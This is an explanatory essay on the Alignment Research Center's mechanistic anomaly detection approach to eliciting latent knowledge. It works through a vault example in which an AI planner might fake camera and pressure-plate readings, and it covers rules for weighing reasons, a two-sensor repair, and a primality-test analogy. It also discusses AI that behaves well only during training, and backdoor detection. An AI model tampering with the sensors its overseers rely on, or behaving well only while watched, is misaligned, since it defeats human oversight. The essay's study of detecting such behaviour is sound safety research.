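1. Collect a trusted set, made up of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. Find a regularity in the predictor's forecasts for these situations, such as "the diamond looks stable on camera".
3. Explain the regularity from the predictor's weights (the numbers that training has set) and from the kind of inputs in the trusted set. This explanation is the normal reason.
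4. Take a new plan for which the predictor also forecasts a stable diamond.
5. Check whether the normal reason explains this forecast too. If it doesn't, treat the plan as tampering.

The regularity is much more specific than "the picture looks fine." Millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show it from different angles that agree, and its position and appearance hardly change over time. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Xu said that such a pattern needs an explanation, because random pixels would never form a diamond.

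One explanation is that the developers trained the predictor to match reality, and in reality the cameras do show a stable diamond. The Alignment Research Center calls this the teleological explanation, meaning that it appeals to the purpose of the training. It is true but doesn't help with the test, because it also applies to plan B. The predictor forecasts a diamond under plan B because the developers trained it to match real footage, and the real footage would be yesterday's recording.

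The test needs a mechanistic explanation, one that treats the predictor as a fixed set of weights and ignores how it was trained. The weights and inputs are enough to determine the output, so there should be some account of how this computation produces this pattern from these inputs. Under plan B, that account has to involve the recording.

The normal reason the picture looks right depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object whose properties stay fixed. A more complex one might simulate light reflecting from atoms, so that the steady picture is a complicated consequence of the simulated physics. The owner needs only the trusted set. Nobody has to know in advance which kind of predictor training has produced, and she doesn't have to label any case that might fool her.

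The post illustrates the definition with two sensors on a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid, at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). Each sensor reports whether its cell is alive. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to get from the first sensor to the second. In the trusted set, whenever the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. In the new case, two separate gliders hit the two sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same and both sensors work perfectly, but the normal reason for those readings doesn't apply because no glider has travelled from one sensor to the other.

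### Testing the definition on the vault's fakes

For a predictor that simulates physics, the normal reason the diamond looks steady on camera has roughly three parts. The camera's file records light from the pedestal, the atoms on the pedestal keep the same arrangement from frame to frame, and they do so because the forces between them are strong enough to withstand small jolts.

| Case | File records light from the pedestal | Atoms there keep their arrangement | Forces between the atoms are the cause | Verdict |
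|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disturbs the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal |
| A screen covers the lens during a theft | No | No | No | Abnormal |
| A robber swaps in a fake between two frames | Yes | No | No | Abnormal |
| A robber swaps in an exact replica | Yes | Yes | No | Abnormal |
| A robber rigs the camera but never steals | No | Yes | Yes | Abnormal |

The exact replica, which any definition based on the state of the vault in the morning would miss, fails only on the last part. This result depends on how deep the explanation goes, because the replica would pass if the explanation stopped at "the atoms keep their arrangement". A predictor that treats the diamond as a single basic object would presumably detect the replica sooner, since a different object is now on the pedestal.

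The Alignment Research Center suggests that it may be fundamentally impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. The diamond appears for the normal reason only if the camera is recording light from it on the pedestal, and a robber has to remove it from the pedestal to steal it.

That argument covers only thefts that move the diamond. In Charlie Steiner's heist, the thief relies on forged evidence and the real diamond never leaves its pedestal, so the picture looks right for the normal reason. But the owner never meant the camera to guard against forged papers.

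The definition does better than the earlier ones on the cases where they disagreed. It flags the robot arm that slides a photograph in front of the lens, which a ban on camera commands would allow, and it flags plan B on all five burglary nights, including the two on which the diamond happens to survive. It also flags the plan that both bolts the door and plays the recording, because the picture comes from the recording and not from the diamond.

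The test also flags some things that nobody would call tampering. If a worn-out camera freezes, the picture no longer depends on what is on the pedestal. If the jeweller cleans the diamond between two frames, the picture is steady only because he put the stone back carefully. So the test really detects pictures that can't be relied on in the usual way, and tampering is the most worrying cause. An owner might accept that, but the test may also flag an unfamiliar but honest defence, which she would mind much more.

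The trusted set has to be free of tampering. If a screen had covered the lens since before the first frame, every "trusted" picture would show the screen, and the normal reason for the picture looking right would be that the screen displays a diamond.

### The general problem

ARC calls the general task mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual things. In the interview with Filan, Xu gave the example of a factory that measures each product and rejects any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Plan B's footage would pass such an inspection because it looks exactly like footage from a good night.

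Mechanistic anomaly detection looks instead for unusual ways of producing an output. An unfamiliar input need not count as an anomaly, since a model that has learned to add may use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has ever seen. Xu and Filan discussed an AI that checks the date every morning and behaves well only before day 50. If its training covers 40 days, any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the test can raise an alarm even if the input looks ordinary and before anyone knows what the AI will do next.

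The Alignment Research Center states the problem with three ingredients:

- a function *f* that takes an input and returns a number;
- a training set *D*, on which *f* varies around its mean E[*f*];
- a new input *x*\*.

The question is how much of the deviation

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the normal reasons, meaning those that explain why *f* varies on *D*, and how much comes from something new.

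In the vault, *x*\* is a plan with the early footage, and *f* is the predictor followed by a check on whether its forecast shows the diamond safe. The planner can stay outside *f*, in which case, as Xu suggested, the test covers only how the plan would produce its picture, not how the vault came up with the plan.

Plans A and B from the first example illustrate the question. Suppose the camera has an average 90% chance of showing the diamond on the trusted set, and the effects of different causes add up.

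| Invented figures | Plan A: bolt the door | Plan B: play a recording |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*\*), chance that the camera shows the diamond | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| E[*f*], average on the trusted set | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Deviation to explain | +0.070 | +0.099 |
| Part due to the diamond's being there or not | +0.070 | −0.500 |
| Part due to the recording | 0 | +0.599 |

The two deviations are similar in size. Under plan A, the normal reason accounts for the whole deviation, because the bolt makes the diamond more likely to be there to film. Under plan B, the diamond is there only 40% of the time, so the normal reason alone would make the picture much worse than average, but the recording more than makes up the difference.

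A real network wouldn't come with its causes already separated like this. Doing the separation is most of the problem.

### A rule for several reasons at once

A messy predictor's forecast of a steady diamond probably rests on many reasons, perhaps a thousand rules of thumb for why pictures don't change, and some of them may be bad. Even if nobody tampered with the sensors in the trusted set, the predictor may have assigned a small probability to tampering in some of those situations, so a complete explanation of its forecasts would include tampering. The owner therefore can't approve every reason in the explanation, and she doesn't know which ones to remove.

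The Alignment Research Center proposes a cautious rule, and first states it for a simplified case. Suppose there are *N* separate reasons why the diamond can look safe, and they occur with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub>. The owner doesn't know which are bad, but she has prepared the trusted set carefully enough to believe that the bad ones together make up at most a small share ε of the total. She calls a set of reasons *S* "plausibly good" if it explains nearly all of the reassuring pictures:

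sum of *p*<sub>*k*</sub> over *S* ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)

If her bound is right, the true set of good reasons is one of these sets. For a new plan, she calculates what fraction of the reassuring picture each plausibly good set explains and takes the lowest. If some plausibly good set leaves the picture unexplained, she assumes that set is the true one and rejects the plan.

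Suppose the diamond looks safe for three reasons in the trusted set. On 90% of occasions nobody tries to steal it. On 9.99% somebody tries and the vault stops them. The remaining 0.01% is the chance the predictor gives to tampering. The owner doesn't know which reason is which, but she is confident that bad reasons make up no more than 0.1%, so ε = 0.001 and a plausibly good set of reasons must explain at least 99.9%.

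| Reasons in the set | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, stopped attempt and tampering | 100% | Yes |
| No attempt and stopped attempt | 99.99% | Yes |
| No attempt and tampering | 90.01% | No |
| Stopped attempt and tampering | 10% | No |
| Any one reason alone | 90% at most | No |

Both plausibly good sets include "no attempt" and "stopped attempt". If a new plan makes the diamond look safe by stopping a robbery, both sets explain the picture completely, so the lowest figure is 100% and the plan passes. If a new plan tampers with the camera, the set without tampering explains none of the picture. The lowest figure is then zero, and the owner rejects the plan even though she doesn't know which of the three reasons is tampering.

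Her bound doesn't need to be precise. In this example, any ε from 0.0001 up to just below 0.0999 gives the same results. Below that range, only the full set qualifies and tampering passes. At 0.0999 or above, "no attempt and tampering" also qualifies, and the rule rejects stopped robberies. It would reject them for the same reason if the trusted set contained almost no robberies, which is how a new defence can set off a false alarm.

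When a single reason accounts for the whole picture, the rule depends on whether that reason's share of the trusted cases is larger than ε. The rule can therefore flag ordinary cases when there are many reasons and each is rare. In the post's example, a billion equally common kinds of object permanence keep the picture steady, and ε is one in a billion. Any one of them could be the bad one, so the rule would flag an ordinary night. The Alignment Research Center considers such errors mild and manageable. The owner could prepare a cleaner trusted set and lower ε, or the AI could propose a range of plans whose reasons are spread out as they are in the trusted set, so that the plans don't all depend on one rare reason.

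Real explanations won't divide neatly into separate reasons with probabilities, so the center proposes "sub-explanations", which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignore others. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still explains a share 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.

The rule must allow only sub-explanations that are chosen like terms from a sum, where dropping a mechanism drops it from every case. If a sub-explanation could accept or reject individual cases, someone could always construct one that covered the whole trusted set and left out only the new plan. Every plan would then look suspicious, and the rule would be useless.

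### What could count as an explanation

In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center had no adequate account of what an explanation is, and said that the main purpose of its post was to show why it wanted one. An explanation has to be less than a proof, because nobody expects to prove from the weights of a detailed physical simulator that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next. It also has to be more than the results of running the predictor on many inputs, which would confirm that the diamond usually looks steady but wouldn't identify anything that a new plan might lack.

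ARC's own candidate is the heuristic argument, which gives a best estimate and stays open to revision when someone points out a consideration it has missed. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu set out the problem of making such arguments precise in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, also from November 2022. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

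Xu's conversation with Filan includes a simple example. A camera and a scale each register a diamond half the time. If they were unrelated, they would register one together 25% of the time, but in training they do so 50% of the time. The diamond explains the difference because it sets off both sensors whenever it is there. Adding that fact moves the estimate from 25% to 50%. An explanation of the predictor's forecasts would be a much longer argument of this kind, starting from the weights and adding connections until its estimate matched what the predictor does.

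The other candidate that the Alignment Research Center named is causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research for testing a claim about which parts of a network matter. The tester replaces the activity of every part that supposedly doesn't matter with its activity on some other input, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Suppose the claim is that the forecast depends only on the predictor's representation of the diamond's location. In a tidy predictor, the tester could scramble everything else on the trusted set and the forecasts would hardly change. Under plan B, scrambling would remove the recording, and the forecast would drop from 99.9% to about 40%. The center thought causal scrubbing could fill the same role in its plan, but expected similar difficulties.

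Either way, someone still has to find the explanation. The center called this step quite difficult and saw a good chance that neither its plan nor any other could do it. Christiano was still optimistic, partly because the cases where his ideas for finding explanations failed also seemed to be cases where gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even with correct labels, and any solution to ELK would have to handle those cases. If finding explanations were the only obstacle left, ELK would be a purely algorithmic problem, which he would count as real progress.

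This definition has an exact rule for weighing reasons, but nobody can yet extract those reasons from a network or even define what a reason is. The real-outcome definition has roughly the opposite problem, because everyone understands what it means for the diamond to be gone, but the owner often can't find out whether it is. ARC was betting that it would be easier to define a reason than to get the missing labels for whether the diamond is really there.

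### ARC's work since 2022

In late 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them to detect anomalies. In the 2023 interview with Filan, Xu thought it most likely that none of it would work. But if the basic ideas were right, he expected them to solve several problems together, including ELK and detecting models that behave well only during training.

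Since then, most of the effort has gone into explanation itself. A researcher who first joined the Alignment Research Center as an intern in 2022 wrote for the organisation that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen there. The organisation was describing its own work, but concrete results on estimation support the claim.

The central idea is the matching sampling principle, described in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. The principle is a conjecture that, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as this sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

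Such a method must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The post illustrates this by estimating how many whole numbers below 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the numbers split evenly and that one number's result has no bearing on another's. The 100 results therefore count only for the numbers checked, and the estimate stays at almost exactly 50%. ARC thinks that if the presumption is wrong, there must be a structural reason, which someone could point out to correct the estimate.

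The same caution applies to a vault whose planner may have found a way to fake the picture. A thousand accurate pictures are poor evidence that the next one is accurate if a different mechanism produces it.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best result so far applies to multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Its algorithm calculates statistics of the first layer's activity, such as means and variances, uses them to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and continues to the output. For networks with random weights, this estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has since started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

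The predictor is very different from a random network, because training gives its weights whatever structure lets it forecast footage. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to detect structure as training adds it and pass this to the estimator as advice. In its post, ARC calls this part half-baked and says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

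Mechanistic anomaly detection has become a lower priority. The same post, whose author speaks for himself and not for the organisation, describes it as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. He thinks the hope makes sense when stated in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

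Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its research as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for what a trained network does isn't much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50% likely. To show how far off such explanations are, he points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves problems of a certain type, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

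He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He now mainly wants to use explanations to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. He still believes they would also let developers train a model on the causes of what its sensors show, which is the idea behind the normal reason. ARC hasn't spent much time on that lately, because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

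## Telling a clever defence from a clever fake

The normal-reason test rejects pictures that come about in an unfamiliar way. But the picture is also unfamiliar in origin when the vault saves the diamond by a new method, and the owner built the vault largely because she hoped it would find such methods. If the test rejects new defences along with fakes, she can trust the vault only on nights when familiar defences are enough.

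### Three ways to a good picture

Christiano sets out the problem in the Alignment Research Center's follow-up as a diagram of causes. The diamond can look safe in the morning because:

- nobody tried to steal it;
- somebody tried, and a clever defence stopped them;
- somebody stole it and faked the sensors.

Christiano thinks the test can probably distinguish a fake from a stopped robbery, but it may also distinguish a stopped robbery from a quiet night. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, the test may flag a brilliant defence as strongly as a fake, even if the predictor accurately models how the defence works.

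The rule for weighing reasons shows how this happens. Under this rule, the owner can leave out reasons that account for at most a share ε of the reassuring pictures, and rejects a plan if the remaining reasons might not explain its picture. In the earlier example, stopped robberies made up 9.99% of the trusted cases, too many to leave out. Suppose instead that the vault is in a quiet town. Nobody attempts a theft in 99.94% of the trusted cases, the vault stops a theft in 0.05%, and the predictor assigns the remaining 0.01% to tampering.

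| Reasons in the set | Share explained | Plausibly good if ε = 0.001? | Plausibly good if ε = 0.0003? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt alone | 99.94% | Yes | No |
| No attempt and tampering | 99.95% | Yes | No |
| No attempt and stopped attempt | 99.99% | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Any set without "no attempt" | 0.06% at most | No | No |

With ε at 0.001, "no attempt" is plausibly good by itself. It explains none of the picture when the vault stops a robbery, so the lowest figure is zero and the rule rejects the plan. A fake also scores zero, and the rule accepts a plan only on nights when nobody attempts a robbery.

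A stricter bound would fix this example. With any ε from 0.0001 up to just below 0.0005, every plausibly good set includes stopped robberies, so the honest defence passes and the fake still fails. But the owner would need to know that tampering is rarer than stopped robberies and choose an ε between the two shares. If stopped robberies were rarer, no ε would work, because any bound loose enough to leave out tampering would also leave out stopped robberies. Collecting more quiet nights would only make the share of stopped robberies smaller.

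She could stage robberies to increase it, but this protects only defences that work like those used in the staged robberies. In the interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed a vault that has always stopped robbers by building walls. One day the devil appears, and the vault can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall, and saw cases like this as the main difficulty in applying the test to unfamiliar situations.

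### Whether useful plans need unusual reasons

Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's post, argued that the typical important use of AI looks like the new defence. A drug for a cancer that nobody can treat can't work for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver allowed that there might still be a normal reason for a patient to be judged healthy, but was less sure about designs for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects a star's energy.

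Christiano replied that people want the patient to appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but don't need the patient to stay healthy for the normal reason. The drug can work in a new way as long as the camera shows a healthy patient because it is filming one. Xu similarly wanted the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be there "for any reason". An AI could then protect people from a meteor with an unheard-of shield, but it couldn't fake pictures of them.

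To tell a clever defence from a clever fake, the test has to divide the chain of causes at the diamond. It should accept anything that keeps the diamond safe and check only how a safe diamond leads to a good picture. Christiano also gave two reasons why the test would be useful even if nobody managed to divide the chain.

One is that an AI could, he thought, in many cases carry out plans no person could understand while the camera still showed the diamond for the same reason as before. For instance, the AI might work out an incomprehensible sequence of actions that keeps an ordinary door shut. How much this allows depends on how the AI's internal computation is organised, so the owner can't know in advance which defences she would lose.

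For some purposes, it is enough to flag anything new and have people look at it. Xu described keeping a list of approved mechanisms, starting with those seen in the trusted set. Whenever the system uses a mechanism that isn't on the list, people investigate it and add it if it is harmless. If new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, he expected about one false alarm per million cases. This could work against an AI that behaves well throughout training and then turns on its users, provided they have time to respond.

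It works less well for the vault. Stopping the system to investigate might let the robber escape with the diamond, and the owner may not understand the flagged plan no matter how long she studies it. Christiano acknowledged that both problems arise in high-stakes uses generally, and said ELK has to work in unfamiliar situations.

Some detectors respond to inputs simply because they are unfamiliar. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution (2026)* describes one that measures how far trusted examples account for a model's output. Its main test is finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger, but it is also competitive at detecting inputs outside the usual distribution. That is useful if every unfamiliar input deserves a check, but it could cause false alarms in a vault facing its first robbery.

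Christiano was more confident in this research direction than in his strategy for unfamiliar situations. He argued that ELK is hard and worth solving even when situations don't change, and that researchers probably couldn't say much about the harder case before solving the easier one. That is a good reason to work on the easier case first, but it doesn't address Vaniver's point about where the most valuable uses are.

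### Finding the diamond from two readings

Christiano's proposed repair uses two sensors, the camera and the pressure plate that measures weight under the diamond, to locate the point where the chain should divide. The aim is to trace the causes of both readings back to the first point they have in common.

On a quiet night, the camera shows a diamond and the plate shows the right weight because the diamond is safe. The safe diamond is a common cause of both readings. This is also true after a stopped robbery, because the defence affects the readings only by keeping the diamond safe. After a fake, the camera's reading comes from whatever the robber did to the camera, and the plate's reading comes from whatever he did to the plate. The only common cause is then the robber, whose actions produce the readings without keeping the diamond safe.

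A single sensor isn't enough to locate this point. The causes of its reading form one chain, from "nobody tried to steal it" through "the diamond is safe" and "light reaches the lens" to the picture. Every step is part of the normal reason for the reading, and nothing in the reading marks the diamond as the place to divide the chain. Christiano thinks the problem can't be fixed with one sensor, but he expects the real world to supply a far richer set of relationships than two readings do.

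Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, also argue that a single yes-or-no measurement is insufficient. They suggest that measurements may agree for similar reasons in trusted cases and in real successes, but for a different reason when someone has faked them. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in ordinary data analysis. An odd data point may come from a faulty measurement or from a real change in the process being measured, and the point alone may not show which. The paper uses a causal graph, a map of which variables affect which, to tell the two apart.

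### Which links the explanation keeps

The repair relies on covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. For two sensors that each read 1 for "safe" and 0 for "gone", the covariance is the probability that both read 1, minus the product of their individual probabilities of reading 1. If the diamond is there half the time and both sensors are accurate, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The trusted cases must include some where the diamond is plainly gone, because readings that never change have no covariance to explain.

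Suppose the predictor also gives a 0.01% chance to a robber who fakes both readings. If the effects of the diamond and the robber simply add, and the two are unrelated, then

Cov(camera, plate) = Var(diamond safe) + Var(robber tampers) ≈ 0.25 + 0.0001

where Var, the variance, measures how much something varies from case to case. The robber contributes about 0.04% of the total. If ε is 0.001, or 0.1%, an explanation can leave out his contribution and still count as plausibly good, but it can't leave out the diamond's.

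Christiano's repaired rule looks for the plausibly good explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the two sensors' agreement on the new night. He adds one condition: the explanation must still account for each reading separately. For a fake, it can use these links:

| Link | In the explanation? |
|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Kept |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Kept |
| Diamond safe → camera looks good | Kept |
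| Diamond safe → plate looks good | Kept |
| Var(diamond safe) → Cov(camera, plate) | Kept |
| Robber tampers → camera looks good | Kept |
| Robber tampers → plate looks good | Kept |
| Var(robber tampers) → Cov(camera, plate) | Dropped |

This explanation accounts for the faked camera reading and for the faked weight, but not for their agreement, so the rule rejects the plan.

The extra condition lets an honest defence pass when the vault stops a robbery. Under the original rule, the explanation could leave out "clever defence → diamond safe" because stopped robberies were rare. Now it has to include that link, because it couldn't account for either sensor reading without it. It also has to include the link from the diamond to the covariance, because nearly all the agreement in the trusted set depends on it. Together these links explain why both sensors look good, so the plan passes.

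An explanation can account for both readings without accounting for their both being good, though Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. This is possible because an explanation is treated as a list of permitted steps, and "both fakes happen at once" is a separate step that the trusted set hardly ever needs. Assuming that it never happens might remove a thousandth of the explanation on the trusted set, but it removes the whole explanation on the night when a robber fakes both sensors, and the rule detects that difference.

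Xu's simplest example has five levers, each costing $1 to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth turns on one sensor and the fifth turns on the other. A planner that minimizes the cost of having both sensors on spends $2 on the last two levers and lets the robber in. Under the repaired rule, it has to spend $3 on the wall, even if no trusted case contained a wall.

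Xu didn't mind if the vault flipped all five levers. But a strict interpretation of the rule might rule out that plan, because the fourth and fifth levers explain the two sensor readings separately. An explanation could then leave out the wall, and with it the reason the readings agree. Rejecting the plan might suit the owner, since the faked sensors would hide a theft if the wall ever failed.

### One plan behind both fakes

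The repair's diagram links one robber to both sensors, so it already allows for a single plan to fake both. A robber who fakes both sensors usually has such a plan, which might seem to connect the readings just as the diamond does. But the explanation must include his contribution to the sensors' agreement only if it was large enough in the trusted set. If he almost never faked both sensors there, the rule can still drop his contribution.

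Filan raised a harder version of the objection, in which the AI does the faking and is very good at getting what it wants. "The AI wants both sensors to show a diamond" would then explain both readings at once. Xu replied that wanting a result doesn't bring it about, so the explanation also has to describe how the plan changes the camera and how it changes the plate. He was unsure how accurate this reply was, and conceded that "the AI wanted it, so it happened" sounds like a valid mechanism.

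The objection is strongest if the AI's aim also explains the honest nights. A capable AI makes both sensors look good on those nights too, because it searches for plans that do this. An explanation that cites only this aim covers honest plans and fakes alike, but dropping the aim would leave the trusted cases unexplained. The repair therefore depends on finding an explanation detailed enough to include the diamond's role in producing the sensor readings.

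Xu thought the question became simpler for a model that only predicts. The test would then involve explaining only why the predictor forecasts agreement between the sensors, not how an AI chose the plan. ARC's original vault has this advantage because its planner is separate from its predictor, but a single network that both predicts and plans might lack it.

The repaired test may also accept an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond, which the original test could reject. The replica looks right and weighs the right amount for one shared reason, which is that the right arrangement of atoms is on the pedestal. The original test could reject it because a robber had put the atoms there. If the repaired test accepts any reason for the arrangement to be there, it may accept the replica too. The owner would need other readings, such as a record of where the stone had been, so that the shared reason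 for all the readings lies further back.

### Many small reasons

False alarms can also occur on ordinary nights. In the earlier example of a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, the rule can leave out any one of them. Asking the AI for a range of plans helps because the rule can leave out only one kind. If a thousand plans each rely on a different kind, the remaining kinds still explain 99.9% of the good pictures across the batch.

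Many small reasons are a bigger problem for Xu's list of approved mechanisms. His estimate of one false alarm per million cases assumes that a million trusted cases reveal nearly every mechanism the system ordinarily uses. If there were a billion equally common mechanisms, the trusted cases would reveal only about 0.1% of them, and about 99.9% of new cases would raise an alarm. The estimate therefore holds only if mechanisms are broad enough to recur. Xu expected some of this breadth, as in his example of the model that has learned to add.

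The two-sensor repair should help if the billion small reasons are all ways for the diamond to stay safe. Both readings depend on whichever reason is keeping the diamond safe, so the explanation has to include that reason, just as it has to include a rare defence. The repair wouldn't help if the reasons were different ways for a safe diamond to make the two sensors agree, because the rule could then drop the connection it needs.

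### From trusted cases to harder ones

The repair defines a safe diamond by the sensors in the trusted set, so improving those sensors creates a difficulty. Filan asked whether the test would flag an AI that kept the people watching the cameras healthy and alert, since this could change how closely their reports agree. Xu wasn't sure. As a fallback, he suggested that people make the improvements slowly. If they add a sixth camera to five old ones, the AI ignores it at first. They then use the old cameras to confirm that all is well, collect a new trusted set with all six, and redefine the normal reason.

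The detector has to judge a new defence without a new trusted set. It must generalise from easy cases, and those cases alone don't determine how it will do so. Roger and colleagues want a detector that accepts real successes even when they fall outside the trusted set. But a model trained only on trusted cases might learn to check either whether the diamond is there or whether all the sensors show it there, which is the same choice as between the direct translator and the human simulator.

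Any method that avoids this choice needs an assumption about how models generalise. Roger and colleagues state theirs for exclusion fine-tuning, a training method built on an idea similar to Christiano's repair. They assume the model first computes whether the diamond is there and whether there is evidence of tampering with each sensor, and only then combines these to predict the readings. If a model mixes the two from the start, there may be no separate signal of the diamond's presence for the method to learn from.

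## Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

The normal-reason test and its two-sensor repair both need a way to tell which mechanism produced a forecast. Faking the picture and actually protecting the diamond may work in completely different ways, but that only helps the owner if a program can detect the difference with a reasonable amount of computation. If the predictor forecasts a good picture in both cases and computes nothing that distinguishes them, the owner could have the right definition of tampering and still be unable to apply it.

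Writing for the Alignment Research Center in December 2022, Christiano tried to describe what such a predictor would be like. His best example is a test for prime numbers.

### A number that passes for a prime

The Fermat test takes a whole number *n*, picks a random smaller number *a*, and divides *a*<sup>*n*</sup> by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. A prime passes whatever *a* is. Most other numbers soon fail when the test is repeated. For example, 15 passes when *a* is 4 but fails when *a* is 2, because the remainder is 8.

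A few numbers that aren't prime pass for every *a*. They are called Carmichael numbers, and the smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A product of different primes passes for every *a* exactly when, for each prime *p* that divides it, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. A prime such as 563 meets this condition trivially, because its only prime divisor is itself and 562 divides 562. For 561, the three primes give 2, 10 and 16, and all of them happen to divide 560:

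560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

To see why that is enough, take the factor 17. By a theorem of Fermat's, *a*<sup>16</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, unless *a* is a multiple of 17. Since 560 is 35 × 16, *a*<sup>560</sup> also leaves 1, so *a*<sup>561</sup> leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *a* is a multiple of 17, both leave 0. The same argument works for 3 and 11, because 560 is also a multiple of 2 and 10. So *a*<sup>561</sup> − *a* is a multiple of all three primes and therefore of 561. This means 561 passes the test because 560 happens to be divisible by one less than each of its prime factors, whereas a prime passes because it has no smaller factors except 1.

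The Rabin-Miller test detects that 561 is composite by using one more fact about primes. If *p* is prime and *x*<sup>2</sup> leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*, then *p* divides (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). It therefore divides one of the brackets, so *x* leaves remainder 1 or *p* − 1. The test starts from *a*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, repeatedly halves the exponent, and checks which square roots of 1 appear.

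| Power of 2 | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>560</sup> | 1 |
| 2<sup>280</sup> | 1 |
| 2<sup>140</sup> | 67 |
| 2<sup>70</sup> | 166 |
| 2<sup>35</sup> | 263 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 that is neither 1 nor 560. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only such roots. The factors of 561 can also be found from 67, because 67 − 1 = 66 is a multiple of 3 and 11, and 67 + 1 = 68 is a multiple of 17.

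A standard way to calculate 2<sup>561</sup> is by repeated squaring, which goes through 2<sup>35</sup>, 2<sup>70</sup>, 2<sup>140</sup> and 2<sup>280</sup>. So the 67 already appears in the middle of the Fermat test, although the test uses only the final remainder. Someone who inspected the intermediate steps would find the evidence, but she would have to know why a 67 matters.

### From numbers to plans

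Christiano compared the passing numbers to cameras that show smiling people. The comparison carries over to the diamond:

| Numbers | Vault |
|---|---|
| The Fermat calculation | The predictor |
| *n* passes | The forecast footage shows the diamond |
| *n* is prime | The diamond is safe |
| *n* is a Carmichael number | The plan fakes the footage |
| Some further property that *n* must have | Whatever else the plan must do, such as work during a burglary |
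| The Rabin-Miller test | A program that separates honest plans from fakes |

There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so anyone who tests random numbers will hardly ever meet one. They become a problem when a search adds a condition that primes rarely or never meet. Suppose a program looks for a number above 3 that passes the Fermat test for every *a* and is also a multiple of 3. No prime qualifies, so the program rejects every number until it reaches 561, which is a Carmichael number. A planner is in a similar position when burglars make good honest plans scarce but faking the sensor readings still works.

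The Rabin-Miller test solves the problem for numbers, but mathematicians did not have it until the 1970s. Christiano worries that training might produce a predictor that resembles the Fermat test while nobody has a method for finding the counterpart of Rabin-Miller.

### The conjecture and its odds

ARC's preferred plan in 2022 relied on the conjecture that whenever a function can return 1 through either of two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient discriminator exists. A discriminator is a program that takes any input for which the function returns 1 and identifies which mechanism was responsible.

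Christiano didn't know of any case where two mechanisms couldn't be told apart. If a function returns 1 whenever A or B holds, a discriminator can check A and B separately. A less obvious case is the determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid, it is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. The grid with rows (2, 0) and (5, 0) has a determinant of zero because both products contain a zero. The grid with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) also has a determinant of zero, but only because its two products are both 12. A discriminator can tell these cases apart by replacing every nonzero number with a new random one. The first determinant will still be zero, but the second almost certainly won't be.

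Christiano also thought it would be odd for a hidden structure inside a calculation to affect the result without leaving anything to detect. But he pointed out that a calculation's result can depend on structure the calculation never makes explicit. For example, a primality test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors.

He had two larger doubts. The conjecture covers every possible calculation, so it would have consequences for number theory, physical systems and neural networks, and claims that sweeping are usually false. A failure to find counterexamples is also weak evidence for it, especially when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for outsiders to look for them. People defending the conjecture might also be tempted to change the definition to accommodate any awkward case.

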